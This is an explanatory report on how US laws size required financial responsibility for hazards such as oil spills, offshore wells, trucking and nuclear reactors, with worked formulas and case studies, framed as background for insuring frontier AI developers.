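# How statutes set required amounts of financial responsibility for hazardous activities, and what could work for frontier AI

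## What a required amount is and how it differs from a liability limit

Many laws let a firm run a dangerous activity only if it first proves it could pay a stated sum for the harm it might cause. This proof is called financial responsibility, and the sum is the required amount. In the United States, such laws cover oil tankers, nuclear reactors, coal mines and many other activities, and legislators have set the sums in very different ways. The question of how to set the sum is newer for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

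Under the U.S. Code's *Financial responsibility* section for oil spills, for example, the Treasury must withhold clearance from a vessel that lacks proof of financial responsibility, and the government may also turn the vessel away or hold it in port. A ship found in US waters without the proof is subject to seizure and forfeiture. The requirement covers tank vessels over 100 gross tons (a measure of a ship's internal volume) and most other vessels over 300. The Coast Guard issues the certificates, and it explained in the Federal Register (2021) that the aim is to ensure, before any spill, that the people responsible for a ship have the money to meet their liabilities. The required sum rises with the ship's tonnage. An owner with several ships need prove only the sum for the one with the largest potential liability, so a fleet of forty tankers may carry no more security than that one ship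 would alone, which in effect relies on no two of them having bad spills at once.

### What counts as proof

According to the website PolicyRisk, the oil statute accepts insurance, surety bonds, guarantees, letters of credit and self-insurance as forms of financial responsibility. The reactor and mining laws accept much the same forms.

With insurance, a firm pays a premium and an insurer pays claims up to a ceiling. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* for coal mining describe a surety bond as a firm's promise to pay the government a fixed sum, backed by a licensed surety company. Sureties normally expect the firm to repay them afterwards, so a bond is more like a loan of credit than a transfer of risk. With a letter of credit, a bank takes the surety's place. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), mining regulators accept one as collateral only if the bank cannot revoke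 it and will pay only the regulator. A guarantee is another company's promise to pay if the firm does not, and for ships at least one guarantor must be a parent or affiliate of the operator. With self-insurance, the firm shows that it has enough money to cover the required amount itself.

These forms are not equally reliable. An insurer's promise does little for a fisherman with oiled nets if the insurer can refuse to deal with him, so the Coast Guard makes every guarantor agree that claimants may sue it directly. The guarantor keeps only a few defences, including the shipowner's own defences, the owner's wilful misconduct, and the objection that the claims exceed the sum guaranteed. Self-insurance gives claimants no outside party to sue, so the Coast Guard requires a self-insurer's working capital and net worth to each match the required amount, counting only assets in the United States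 but liabilities worldwide. A self-insurer that no longer meets these requirements has five days to report it. Even so, an accident large enough to require the money may also ruin the firm that is supposed to pay.

### Why the law asks for it

A firm is judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages it might owe. Logue points out in *Solving the Judgment-Proof Problem* that this defeats both purposes of liability, because the firm does not bear the full cost of its accidents and its victims are not fully compensated. The standard analysis is by the economist Steven Shavell. His *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) gives the example of a person with assets of $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but his expected liability is only $1,000 because he can lose no more than he owns. He will therefore take up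 the activity whenever it is worth more than $1,000 to him, and he will take too few precautions. If the accident happens, his victims will be left with $900,000 of uncompensated losses. If he is required to buy $500,000 of cover at a fair price, he pays a premium of $5,000 and so bears at least half of the expected harm.

The required amount need not equal the whole harm. Let x be what a person spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, h the harm and y his assets. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)h, but he chooses the level that minimises x + p(x)min(y, h). Requiring assets equal to h would align the two for everyone who could meet the requirement, but it would also exclude poor people whose activity is worth more than the harm it risks. Shavell shows that the best pure asset requirement is always below h. If the state lowers the requirement slightly from h, the people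 newly admitted have assets almost equal to the harm. Those among them who should have stayed out therefore do almost no net damage, while those who should take part bring a real gain. Compulsory insurance excludes fewer people, because a premium is far smaller than the sum it insures, but some people cannot afford even the premium.

Whether a higher required amount makes people more careful depends on whether insurers can observe their care. If they can, more cover gives the customer a stronger motive for safety. In Shavell's example, cutting the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves an uninsured person $100 in expected liability, but takes $500 off the premium of someone with $500,000 of cover. If insurers cannot observe care, cover makes people careless. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, imagines an electric utility worth $200 million that must carry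 a $1 billion policy on its nuclear plant. The utility may decide against extra inspections or better training that would not change its premium, though without the policy it would have had its own $200 million to protect. In the model, people take no care at all when full cover is compulsory and insurers cannot observe care. The deterrence argument for a high required amount therefore depends heavily on insurers being able to inspect what they insure. The compensation argument does not, because victims need the money either way.

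### Four sums that people confuse

People arguing about these laws often confuse four amounts: the harm an accident could do, the most the law can make a firm pay for it, the sum the firm must prove it can pay, and the cost of providing that proof. For US reactors, these amounts differ so much that confusing them is a serious mistake. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a fact sheet of July 2025, gives the insurance figures, and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) compares the liability limit with the damage at Fukushima, the Japanese plant that released radiation in 2011.

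| Quantity | Meaning | US reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | What an accident could cost everyone it hurts | More than $90 billion at Fukushima |
| Liability limit | The most the law can make those responsible pay for one accident | About $16.3 billion |
| Required amount | The sum for which a firm must hold proof | $500 million of insurance per site, plus a duty to share in an industry-wide levy |
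| Premium | The yearly price of the insurance | About $1.1 million for a site with one reactor |

The Fukushima figure in the top row comes from media reports, and three reactors there released radiation at once. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, so the shortfall would be closer to half than to four-fifths. At the other end of the table, the premium is about one five-hundredth of the cover it buys. If every claim exhausted the policy and insurers charged only their expected losses, that premium would imply one such accident per site about every 450 years. Real premiums also pay for small claims and overheads, so the implied chance of a total loss is even lower. A very large required amount may therefore cost a firm little.

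Statutes relate the required amount to the liability limit in different ways. For ships, the two are equal. The law caps what an owner owes for a spill and requires proof that the owner can pay that amount, so when the cap rises, the required amount rises too. But an owner can lose the right to limit liability, and the statute requires proof only up to the limit. An owner who loses that right may therefore owe much more than any guarantor has promised to pay.

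The amount that offshore oil facilities must prove they can pay is lower than the amount they could owe. PolicyRisk puts the basic requirement at $35 million for facilities beyond a state's seaward boundary, and the President can raise it to as much as $150 million depending on the risk.

The insurance that each reactor site buys covers only part of a much larger liability limit. The U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* section sets this insurance, called the primary layer, at the most that private insurers will sell on reasonable terms. The primary layer pays first. If damage from an accident exceeds it, every reactor owner owes a further payment, called a retrospective premium. The liability limit is the sum of the primary layer, these premiums and a small surcharge. This reverses the order of reasoning used for ships, because Congress first looked at how much protection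 the industry could provide and then capped liability at that amount.

American coal law, as published by GovInfo, requires a mine operator to post a bond large enough for the regulator to finish restoring the land if the operator abandons the work, and never less than $10,000. The bond secures the operator's duty to restore the land, and that duty has no cost limit. States may substitute another system, but under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) it must both supply enough money to complete the restoration and give the operator a substantial economic reason to do the job itself. These two requirements correspond to Shavell's concerns, compensation and deterrence.

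### The chance that the money runs out

Shavell's example has a single possible loss of known size, but most hazards can cause losses ranging from minor to catastrophic. This range is usually described by exceedance probability, the chance that a loss is larger than a given sum.

A graph can show the chance that a required amount will fall short. The horizontal axis is the size of the loss, and the vertical axis is the chance that a year brings a loss greater than that. The curve starts at the chance of any loss at all and can only fall or stay level as it moves right, because a loss that exceeds $100 million also exceeds $10 million. For a hypothetical plant, the chance might be 5% at the left edge, 1% at $10 million and 0.2% at $100 million. The curve's height at the required amount is the chance that the security will fall short. With a requirement of $10 million, that happens in one year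 out of a hundred, on average. The plant would need ten times as much security to reduce that to one year in five hundred. A legislature that picks a dollar figure accepts some chance of a shortfall, even if nobody has calculated it.

The same picture holds the other quantities. Let L be the loss in a year and A the required amount. The average yearly payment under a policy that covers losses up to A is

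E[min(L, A)] = ∫₀ᴬ P(L > x) dx,

which is the area under the curve to the left of the line. A fair premium equals that area. In Shavell's example the curve runs flat at 1% as far as $1,000,000 and then drops to zero, and the areas are simple rectangles: $1,000 up to the person's assets, $5,000 up to the cover he buys, $10,000 for the whole. The liability limit is a second vertical line. Where it stands to the right of the required amount, the strip between them holds losses that the firm would owe without having shown that it can pay. Beyond the limit lie losses that the firm does not owe at all.

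The crossing height shows how likely a shortfall is, but not how large it would be. Two hazards can have the same 1% chance of exceeding $10 million, even if the worst case is $12 million for one and billions for the other. The area under the curve to the right of the line is much larger for the second hazard. For heavy-tailed losses, whose exceedance probability falls so slowly that rare events make up much of the total, that area can be most of the harm.

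### Five tests for a sizing method

A sizing method is the rule a statute or agency uses to set the required amount. One can judge any such rule by five criteria, and no rule is likely to do well on all of them.

The required amount should rise with the hazard, so that a firm able to do more harm has to prove it can pay more. When nobody can measure the potential harm directly, lawmakers use a size proxy, an easily measured feature such as tonnage or computing power. How well the proxy works depends on how closely size is linked to damage.

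An official should be able to compute the required amount before any accident, from facts that the firm cannot readily dispute or disguise. This tends to make the amount less accurate, because a fact that is easy to verify, such as the tonnage on a ship's certificate, does not measure what the ship's worst spill would cost.

Firms have to be able to obtain the security that a statute requires. Shavell's 1986 paper describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars in losses but has an expected loss of only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude operators who would willingly pay the $100,000. Insurance can allow them to operate, but if nobody sells it, the requirement effectively bans all but the richest firms.

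The amount should also keep up with prices and technology. The reactor law adjusts for inflation every five years. Technology is harder to account for, because a new design can change the hazard without changing the feature the statute measures.

A method for setting a required amount is incomplete until the law also settles who bears the losses above it. If the law assigns those losses to no one, the victims bear them. For oil spills, a federal fund compensates claimants and then takes over their rights against the spiller. For reactors, Congress has committed to review any accident whose damages exceed the liability limit and to take whatever action it finds necessary for full compensation. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that the act does not specify where the money would come from.

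## Fixed sums and amounts scaled to vessel tonnage

The simplest way to set a required amount is to write a dollar figure into the rules, as the United States does for trucking. A company that hauls general freight between states for hire must hold at least $750,000 of cover for injuries and property damage. That figure has not changed since it took effect on January 1, 1985. The regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, told Congress in February 2026 that about 456,000 freight carriers have to file proof of cover (FMCSA 2026).

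A fixed sum can still vary by category. Carriers of oil and certain other hazardous materials must show $1 million in financial responsibility, and carriers of the more dangerous materials must show $5 million. Bus operators need $1.5 million for vehicles with up to 15 seats and $5 million for larger ones. Categories like these are easy to check, but the required amount jumps at each boundary, so a bus company must show more than three times as much for a vehicle with 16 seats as for one with 15.

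### Forty years of inflation

According to FMCSA, $750,000 in 1985 had the same general purchasing power as about $2.2 million in 2024. Medical prices rose faster, by 4.2% a year compared with 2.8%, so the equivalent adjusted for medical prices is $3.7 million, and the minimum has lost four-fifths of its value. The medical measure is probably the better guide to whether victims get paid. A study that the agency funded in 2013, by the Transportation Department's Volpe center, found that medical costs were the main reason the minimums no longer covered catastrophic crashes.

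The answer also depends on the starting year. *Amendment Offered by Mr. García of Illinois* (García, 2026) counts from 1980, when Congress enacted the figure, and arrives at $5.8 million for 2025.

The best evidence on how often crash claims exceed $750,000 is more than ten years old. In 2013 the American Trucking Associations, the industry's trade body, used records from two of the ten largest truck insurers to estimate that 1.40% of claims exceed $500,000, 0.73% exceed $1 million, and 0.31% exceed $2 million. Interpolating between these figures would put the chance of a claim above $750,000 at just under 1%, which fits the Volpe study's estimate that fewer than 1% of commercial vehicle crashes cause losses above the minimums.

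However, the rare large claims account for much of the money. The Trucking Alliance, a coalition of freight companies, had its members track 8,692 settlements between 2005 and 2011. If every company had carried only the minimum, 42% of the companies' total exposure would have exceeded their cover. The Alliance campaigns for a higher minimum, its members volunteered the data, and FMCSA has not verified either set of figures. The two findings are compatible, because a sum can be enough for 99 claims in 100 and still leave a large share of the losses uncovered.

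Most carriers buy more insurance than the law requires. In the insurers' records, 83% of policies for heavy trucks were written for exactly $1 million and 6.5% for less, not counting any extra cover bought separately. The outdated minimum therefore directly affects a small group of carriers, probably those with the least money of their own to pay a victim.

A commission that advised Congress in 1979 foresaw the problem. According to García's amendment, it recommended $1 million, or another minimum "sufficient to require periodic 'on site' inspection" by the insurer, with regular updates. The inspection test is an unusual way to set a minimum because it depends on how much an insurer must have at stake before it will inspect the trucks. This addresses Shavell's worry that coverage makes people careless when insurers cannot observe them. Congress chose the lower figure and did not provide for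 automatic updates.

FMCSA can raise the minimum by regulation, and a 2012 law requires a new assessment of the levels every four years. The agency asked for evidence in 2014, received almost 2,200 comments, and gave up in 2017 because it still lacked data on premiums and on how far claims exceed policy limits. Its 2026 report describes much the same obstacle. Companies settle many lawsuits under confidentiality agreements, and insurers treat their claims records as proprietary. Anyone who wants to change a fixed sum has to justify the change each time, and the firms that would have to pay hold most of the evidence.

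Congress has not raised the amount either. The highway bill covered in FreightWaves' *House Democrats succeed in boosting trucking insurance to $2 million* passed the House by 221 votes to 201 in 2021, but the increase never became law. In May 2026 García proposed $5 million, adjusted for medical inflation every five years. He then withdrew the amendment, as Eno Center for Transportation's *Live Coverage of the T&I Mark-up of BUILD America 250* records, and the committee approved the bill without it by 62 votes to 2. OOIDA, an association of small truckers, had already called such increases unnecessary and warned the committee that the association might not support the bill if one were added.

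### The Oil Pollution Act formula

The rules for ships avoid two of these weaknesses, at least in principle: the amount grows with the vessel, and the statute orders regular adjustments for inflation. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, a year after the tanker Exxon Valdez released about 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. Under the act, the owner's liability limit for oil is the greater of two figures:

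oil amount = max(rate × gross tons, minimum)

Both the rate and the minimum depend on the class of vessel. The 1990 and 2006 figures below come from the Federal Register (2008), and the current ones from the Coast Guard's *Consumer Price Index Adjustments of Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Limits* (2022).

| Vessel | 1990 | 2006 | Since March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hull tanker over 3,000 tons | $1,200 per ton or $10 million | $3,000 per ton or $22 million | $4,000 per ton or $29,591,300 |
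| Double-hull tanker over 3,000 tons | $1,200 per ton or $10 million | $1,900 per ton or $16 million | $2,500 per ton or $21,521,000 |
| Double-hull tanker of 3,000 tons or less | $1,200 per ton or $2 million | $1,900 per ton or $4 million | $2,500 per ton or $5,380,300 |
| Any vessel other than a tanker | $600 per ton or $500,000 | $950 per ton or $800,000 | $1,300 per ton or $1,076,000 |

"Tanker" here includes barges that carry oil in bulk. In 2006 Congress set a higher rate for single-hull tankers than for double-hull ones, so the formula depended on a ship's design as well as its size. Single-hull tankers have been barred from carrying oil in US waters since 2015, so the distinction no longer matters in practice. The Coast Guard still updates their rate because the statute continues to list them.

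The sum on a ship's certificate of financial responsibility combines the oil amount with a second amount under the separate federal law on hazardous substances. The second amount is $300 per gross ton, with a minimum of $5 million if the ship carries such substances as cargo and $500,000 if it does not. Neither the 2006 increase nor the later inflation adjustments changed this amount, so it loses value to inflation, as the truck minimum does.

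Three hypothetical vessels show how the calculation works. None of them carries hazardous substances as cargo.

| Vessel | Oil amount | Hazardous-substance amount | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-hull tanker, 160,000 tons | $400,000,000 | $48,000,000 | $448,000,000 |
| Double-hull tank barge, 1,000 tons | $5,380,300 | $500,000 | $5,880,300 |
| Cargo ship, 50,000 tons | $65,000,000 | $15,000,000 | $80,000,000 |

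The tonnage rates set the required amounts for the large tanker and the cargo ship. For the barge, the rate would give only $2.5 million, so the minimum applies. The total on the certificate is also more than the money available after an oil spill, because its two parts cover different events and a guarantor does not have to put the whole total towards a spill of oil alone. Victims of the tanker's spill could count on $400 million, since the other $48 million is for a different kind of accident.

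The two minimums for tankers make the limit jump just above 3,000 tons. A double-hull barge of exactly 3,000 tons has an oil limit of $7.5 million. At 3,001 tons the higher minimum applies, and the limit is $21.5 million. It stays there up to about 8,600 tons, above which the per-ton rate gives a larger amount. An owner ordering a new barge therefore has a reason to keep it at or just below 3,000 tons, although doing so would not make the barge less dangerous.

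### Keeping the rates up to date

The act requires an inflation adjustment at least every three years, but the rates did not change between 1990 and 2006, when Congress raised them itself. The Coast Guard then adjusted them in 2009, 2015, 2019 and December 2022, so the interval has always been longer than the law allows. The rates that took effect in March 2023 were still current in a May 2026 Coast Guard report to Congress.

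The Coast Guard adjusts every limit by the percentage change in the annual consumer price index since the last adjustment. Because the law leaves no discretion in this calculation, the agency can skip the usual round of public comment. The last increase was 7.91%, based on the change in prices between 2018 and 2021. By the time it took effect, prices had risen by roughly another 10%.

The double-hull rate has slightly more than doubled since 1990, which is about how much consumer prices rose between 1990 and 2021. The adjustments have therefore roughly maintained the real value that Congress chose in 1990, whether or not that value was right. Because they are based on general consumer prices, the limits will fall behind oil cleanup costs if those costs rise faster, as the truck minimum fell behind medical bills.

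Increases in the amount owners must prove they can pay have also lagged behind increases in their liability. The 2006 increase in liability limits applied to tankers from that October, but the amount owners had to prove stayed at the old level until the Coast Guard rewrote its rules, and owners had until January 15, 2009 to comply. For more than two years, the owner of a double-hull tanker could owe $1,900 per ton but had to prove the ability to pay only $1,200. According to the Federal Register, the proof requirement now refers directly to the liability limits, and owners normally have 90 days after an adjustment to meet the new amount.

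### The international formula

Most other maritime countries use the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, which the United States has not joined. It also scales the owner's limit to tonnage, but it adds a ceiling. The convention expresses its amounts in special drawing rights, a unit of account of the International Monetary Fund worth roughly $1.40. For a tanker of g gross tons, the limit in millions of these units is

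- 4.51, if g is 5,000 or less;
- 4.51 + 0.000631 × (g − 5,000), if g is between 5,000 and 140,000;
- 89.77, if g is more than 140,000.

For the 160,000-ton tanker this gives about $126 million, less than a third of the American figure. For the 1,000-ton barge it gives about $6.3 million, slightly more than the American oil amount. So the convention's limits are higher than the American amounts for the smallest tankers and much lower for the largest. But the convention requires insurance only for ships carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo, and many of the smallest tankers carry less than that. The owners of those tankers have a liability limit but no required amount of insurance.

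An earlier version of this formula applied when the tanker Prestige broke up off north-western Spain in November 2002. It set the owner's limit at 3 million units for the first 5,000 tons plus 420 units for each ton above that. The ship measured 42,820 tons, so the limit was 3,000,000 + 420 × 37,820, or about 18.9 million units (roughly €22.8 million). Spanish courts eventually put the losses at more than €1 billion, so the limit covered less than 3% of them. An international fund financed by companies that receive oil brought the total available under the conventions to about €171.5 million.

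Higher rates would have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Today's convention formula would give the Prestige a limit of about $40 million. The current American rate for a single-hull tanker would give $171 million, still a small part of the loss. The tonnage formula reflected the fact that the Prestige was a mid-sized tanker, but not that it carried heavy fuel oil, which is sticky and slow to break down, or that it sank near a long coastline with large fisheries.

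### Ninety-seven spills above the limits

Under a 2006 law, the Coast Guard reports to Congress on spills that cost more than the liability limits. In its May 2026 report, it counted 97 such spills from vessels, which together cost about $2.9 billion. The public fund that pays the excess bears 68.3% of that, or about $2 billion, and the owners bear the remaining roughly $0.9 billion.

The spills on the list cost an average of about $30 million, of which the owner's share was about $9.5 million. Even at the 1990 rates, a 50,000-ton tanker had a limit of $60 million, so large tankers can make up only a small part of the list. Most of the vessels must have had low limits because they were small or were not tankers.

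The Coast Guard also calculates how high the limits would have to be for owners to bear half the cost. *Oil Pollution Act Liability Limits in 2019* (2020), an earlier report in the series, includes an attachment on this question and a list of spills by vessel type. The 2026 totals allow a rough check. To bear half the cost, owners would have to pay about $1.45 billion instead of $0.9 billion, an increase of 58%. If every limit rose by the same percentage, the limits would have to rise by at least 58%, and probably by more, because some spills only just exceed their limits, and a higher limit brings in no more money once the owner is paying the full cost.

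The 68.3% figure covers only spills that exceeded their liability limits, so the fund has a share in all of them. It excludes spills that stayed within the limits, where the owner was liable for everything. The figure therefore does not mean that the public pays two-thirds of the cost of all oil spills from ships.

A broader sample shows nearly the opposite. FreightWaves' *GAO recommends Coast Guard adjust oil spill cleanup liability limit* describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The review covered 51 vessel spills since 1990 that had each cost more than $1 million, whether or not they exceeded a limit. Together they cost between $860 million and $1.1 billion, and the auditors estimated that the polluters had paid about three-quarters of that. The review dates from 2007 and also leaves out small spills, so the two samples cannot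 be combined into one figure for today. But they are consistent with a formula that covers most spills fully and falls far short for a minority.

The list is still good evidence of where the formula fails, because it shows which vessels exceed their limits and how large the shortfall tends to be. It cannot show how likely a given barge is to exceed its limit, because that would require a count of all the barges and voyages that did not.

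### Why small vessels break the formula

A limit proportional to tonnage tracks the cost of a spill only loosely. A larger tanker can spill more oil because it carries more, but most spills release only part of the cargo, and the cost of each gallon depends on the type of oil, the season and where it comes ashore. A thousand gallons of heavy oil in a marsh can cost more than a much larger amount of light fuel that evaporates at sea.

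Some costs hardly depend on the ship's size. Even a small spill requires crews, boats and floating barriers, and responders may have to pump out or raise a wreck. Suppose a typical spill costs a + bg, where g is the vessel's tonnage, a is the fixed cost of a response and b is the extra cost per ton. A limit of rg, where r is a set amount per ton, can match this cost for large ships, where bg is much larger than a. It will be too low for small ships, because a stays the same as tonnage falls. The statutory minimums are meant to allow for a. If they are set too low, the cost of spills from small vessels will repeatedly exceed the limits.

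Suppose that two double-hull vessels each have a spill costing $30 million, the average on the Coast Guard's list. A 100,000-ton tanker has an oil limit of $250 million, so its owner is liable for the entire cost. A 1,000-ton barge has a limit of $5.4 million, so its owner is liable for 18%. Making each owner pay exactly half would require a rate of $150 per ton for the tanker and $15,000 per ton for the barge, so no single rate could do it. Raising the rate would mainly increase the amounts for large ships, which rarely need higher limits. Raising the current double-hull rate by less than 115% would not change the barge's limit, because the minimum would still apply.

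A size-based rule also suits barges poorly because they often work in rivers, harbours and coastal canals, where spilled oil soon reaches a shore, a water intake or a marina. Fishing boats and other small vessels that carry oil only as fuel can sink in the same places. The liability limit for an oil spill from a 400-ton fishing vessel is $1,076,000. If removing the fuel and cleaning the shore cost $10 million, the owner would owe about a tenth of that.

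In 2007, the Government Accountability Office had similarly advised the Coast Guard to adjust the limits by vessel type. The limits would still depend on tonnage, but barges, fishing boats and large tankers would have different rates and minimums. The minimum matters most for the smallest vessels. Raising it to $15 million for small tank barges would meet the 50% target for an average spill on the list without affecting large ships. Some worthwhile operators might be unable to afford the security, which is the drawback Shavell identified, but the extra insurance may be cheap because large spills are rare.

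### What tonnage does well

Despite these failures, tonnage has advantages as a measure of size. Every large ship already has an official certificate of measurement, so an owner can calculate the required amount in a minute, and an insurer knows its maximum exposure before it signs. Under the Federal Register rule, guarantors may rely on the tonnage shown on the certificate unless they knew, or should have known, that it was wrong. To confirm a ship's hull type or other details, the Coast Guard can consult inspection certificates and the surveys of classification societies, the private bodies that check how ships are built.

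A ship's tonnage can still be ambiguous. Some American ships have two official tonnages, one under an international convention and one under older domestic rules. For these ships, the domestic figure determines whether the 300-ton threshold applies, and the international figure determines the required amount. The regulations take several paragraphs to specify which tonnage applies to ships of which flag. But officials can resolve these definitional disputes before the ship sails, without anyone having to predict where it might run aground.

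The certainty also helps keep the amounts insurable. The Coast Guard did not expect its 7.91% increase to raise insurers' premiums for certificates, because it estimated that the change would affect at most three vessels a year. Thousands of ships therefore carry a higher guarantee at a cost the agency considered negligible. A rule based on each ship's predicted worst spill would be more accurate, but the owner, the insurer and the government could dispute the prediction for every route.

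Tonnage-based amounts also weaken the incentive to take care. Two tankers of the same size and hull type have the same required amount even if one has a well-trained crew and the other has a record of groundings. Insurers can charge the second more, so the premium may reward care even though the required amount does not. But neither the owner nor the insurer has a financial reason to prevent losses above the limit, unless the owner's conduct is bad enough to forfeit it. Losses above the limit make up about two-thirds of the total on the Coast Guard's list.

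### Who pays the excess

For oil spills in the United States, the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which the Coast Guard administers, pays costs above the owner's liability limit. The fund can also finance the response immediately if the owner does not pay promptly. An owner that has spent more than the limit can ask the fund to repay the difference.

For example, in 2004 the tanker Athos I struck an abandoned anchor in the Delaware River and leaked about 264,000 gallons of heavy crude. The owner carried out the clean-up, which cost about $133 million. Its liability was limited to about $45 million, so the federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund repaid it the remaining $88 million. The government later pursued the company that had chartered the ship, and in 2020 the Supreme Court found that the company had breached its promise to provide a safe berth. Congress raised the liability limits in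 2006 through the Delaware River Protection Act.

Historically the fund's main income has been a tax on crude oil and imported petroleum products. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), the tax began at 5 cents a barrel in 1990, lapsed at the end of 1994, returned in 2006, and lapsed again throughout 2019. By then the rate had risen to 9 cents. The IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026) confirmed that the tax expired again on December 31, 2025, and The Tax Adviser still described it as expired in June 2026.

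For now, the fund can cover its spending without the tax. Its balance grew from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in late 2024, and its interest income that year, $362 million, exceeded its recent annual spending. The public share of all 97 spills on the Coast Guard's list would come to about a fifth of that balance. The combination of a crude tonnage formula and a large fund has compensated ordinary victims fairly well, because when the formula sets a limit too low, the fund pays the shortfall before victims bear any loss.

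The tax does much less for deterrence, because the people who finance the excess are mostly not the people whose vessels cause it. The tax on a barrel is the same whether a careful or a careless operator carries it, and Argus Media notes that refiners and importers usually pass the cost on to their customers. The fund covers cargo ships, but their operators do not pay the tax. The fund can also pay to clean up crude from oil sands, which is exempt from the tax because the tax agency decided in 2011 that it fell outside the tax code's definition of crude oil.

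The fund's spending is also capped at $1.5 billion per incident, of which no more than $750 million can go to damage to natural resources. Congress raised these caps from $1 billion and $500 million in a law for the 2023 fiscal year. A very large spill can cost far more than the cap. BP and its partners paid about $67 billion after the Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010, roughly seven times the fund's 2024 balance. Those costs did not count towards the cap, because the companies paid them directly.

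## Amounts based on a predicted worst accident

A regulator can also set the required amount by predicting the worst accident an activity could cause. American regulators do this for offshore oil wells, small nuclear reactors and commercial rocket launches. The prediction is least explicit for wells, where it covers only how much oil might escape. The formula for reactors accounts for where people live. For rockets, where the prediction is most explicit, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) simulates thousands of accidents and calculates what each would cost.

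### Offshore wells

The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) oversees oil production on the outer continental shelf, the seabed under federal control. BOEM's *Coverage Requirements For Worst Case Oil Spill Discharge Volumes* gives the scale that converts the volume of a facility's worst-case spill into a required amount of financial responsibility.

| Worst-case spill | Required amount on the federal shelf |
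|---|---|
| Over 1,000 and up to 35,000 barrels | $35 million |
| Over 35,000 and up to 70,000 barrels | $70 million |
| Over 70,000 and up to 105,000 barrels | $105 million |
| Over 105,000 barrels | $150 million |

Elsewhere the scale has one more step at the bottom, $10 million for spills of up to 10,000 barrels.

The regulation, as published on FindLaw, defines the worst case for a well as four times the uncontrolled flow that the operator estimates for the first 24 hours. The lowest bracket therefore ends at 8,750 barrels a day, and the highest covers anything above 26,250. At the top of each of the first three brackets, the required amount is exactly $1,000 per barrel of the worst-case volume.

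The operator makes the estimate and has a reason to keep it low near a boundary, where ten more barrels a day can double the required amount from $35 million to $70 million. The bureau's director can respond to a low estimate by requiring a higher amount, but not more than $150 million, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rule. An operator that proves it can pay $150 million does not have to calculate a worst case.

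The $35 million minimum and $150 million maximum date from the original rule, issued in 1998 by the bureau's predecessor, the Minerals Management Service (MMS). Consumer prices have roughly doubled since then.

### Deepwater Horizon

The 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout cost far more than the largest amount on the scale. BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico flowed for 87 days. Government scientists estimated that it released about 62,000 barrels a day at first and 4.9 million barrels in all. BP put its own costs at about $65 billion, and the total including its partners' costs was slightly higher. The scale could have required at most $150 million, about a quarter of 1% of BP's costs.

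Most of the gap comes from the four-day assumption and the price per barrel. Four days at 62,000 barrels a day is 248,000 barrels, about a twentieth of what escaped. At the scale's rate of $1,000 a barrel, and with no ceiling, the required amount would have been $248 million for that volume and $4.9 billion for the full 4.9 million barrels. The spill actually cost BP about $13,000 a barrel, or $65 billion in total.

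Even an operator that had predicted the spill perfectly would have had to show only $150 million in financial responsibility, because a flow of 62,000 barrels a day was far into the top bracket.

BP's total includes around $10 billion in fines and penalties, which financial responsibility does not cover, so the comparison makes the rule look somewhat worse than it is. A fairer comparison counts only what the operator of an offshore facility would owe under today's liability limit, which is all the costs of removing the oil plus up to $167.8 million in damages. BP spent about $14 billion on the response and clean-up, so even if it had been able to rely on that limit, it would have owed more than ninety times the highest required amount. That amount is less than the limit on damages alone.

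BP could not have relied on the liability limit, because it does not protect a grossly negligent operator, and a federal court found in 2014 that BP had been grossly negligent. BP could pay because it was one of the largest companies in the world. A small operator with the same well and the same $150 million in proof of financial responsibility would have gone bankrupt and left others to pay most of the bill.

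### Small reactors

Neither tonnage nor barrels reflect how many people are near an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's formula for small reactors does, though only to a limited extent. eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*, from the online edition of the federal regulations, gives the formula:

required amount = $185 × thermal power in kilowatts × population factor

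Thermal power is the heat a reactor produces, usually about three times its electrical output. The operator rounds the result up to the next $100,000, subject to a minimum of $4.5 million and a maximum of $74 million. The formula applies to mid-sized reactors. Most reactors of up to 10 megawatts of heat have fixed amounts between $1 million and $2.5 million, while power reactors of 100 megawatts of electricity or more come under a separate rule that depends on the insurance market.

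The population factor is based on a circle around the reactor whose radius in miles is the square root of the reactor's thermal power in megawatts. For every town or similar district at least partly inside the circle, the population is divided by the square of the distance in miles from the reactor to the district's centre, with any distance below one mile counted as one. The factor is 1 if the results total 1,000 or less. It rises by 0.2 when the total passes 1,000 and again at every further 2,000, reaching its maximum of 2 above 9,000.

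Take a hypothetical reactor with a thermal power of 50 megawatts. The radius is about 7.1 miles, and three towns lie within it.

| Town | Population | Distance in miles | Population ÷ distance² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 2 | 1,500 |
| B | 20,000 | 4 | 1,250 |
| C | 45,000 | 6 | 1,250 |

The total is 4,000, so the population factor is 1.4. The base amount is $185 × 50,000, or $9.25 million. Multiplying by 1.4 gives $12.95 million, which rounds up to $13 million. The 6,000 people two miles away add more to the total than the 45,000 people six miles away, which makes sense for a hazard that thins out as it spreads.

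Now suppose there is also a city of a million people whose centre is eight miles from the reactor. The city has no effect if it lies entirely outside the circle, but if any part of it is inside, its entire population counts. That adds 15,625 to the total and raises the factor to 2, but the required amount rises only to $18.5 million. The required amount for a reactor beside a large city is never more than twice that for an identical reactor in a desert, although an accident near the city could harm thousands of times as many people.

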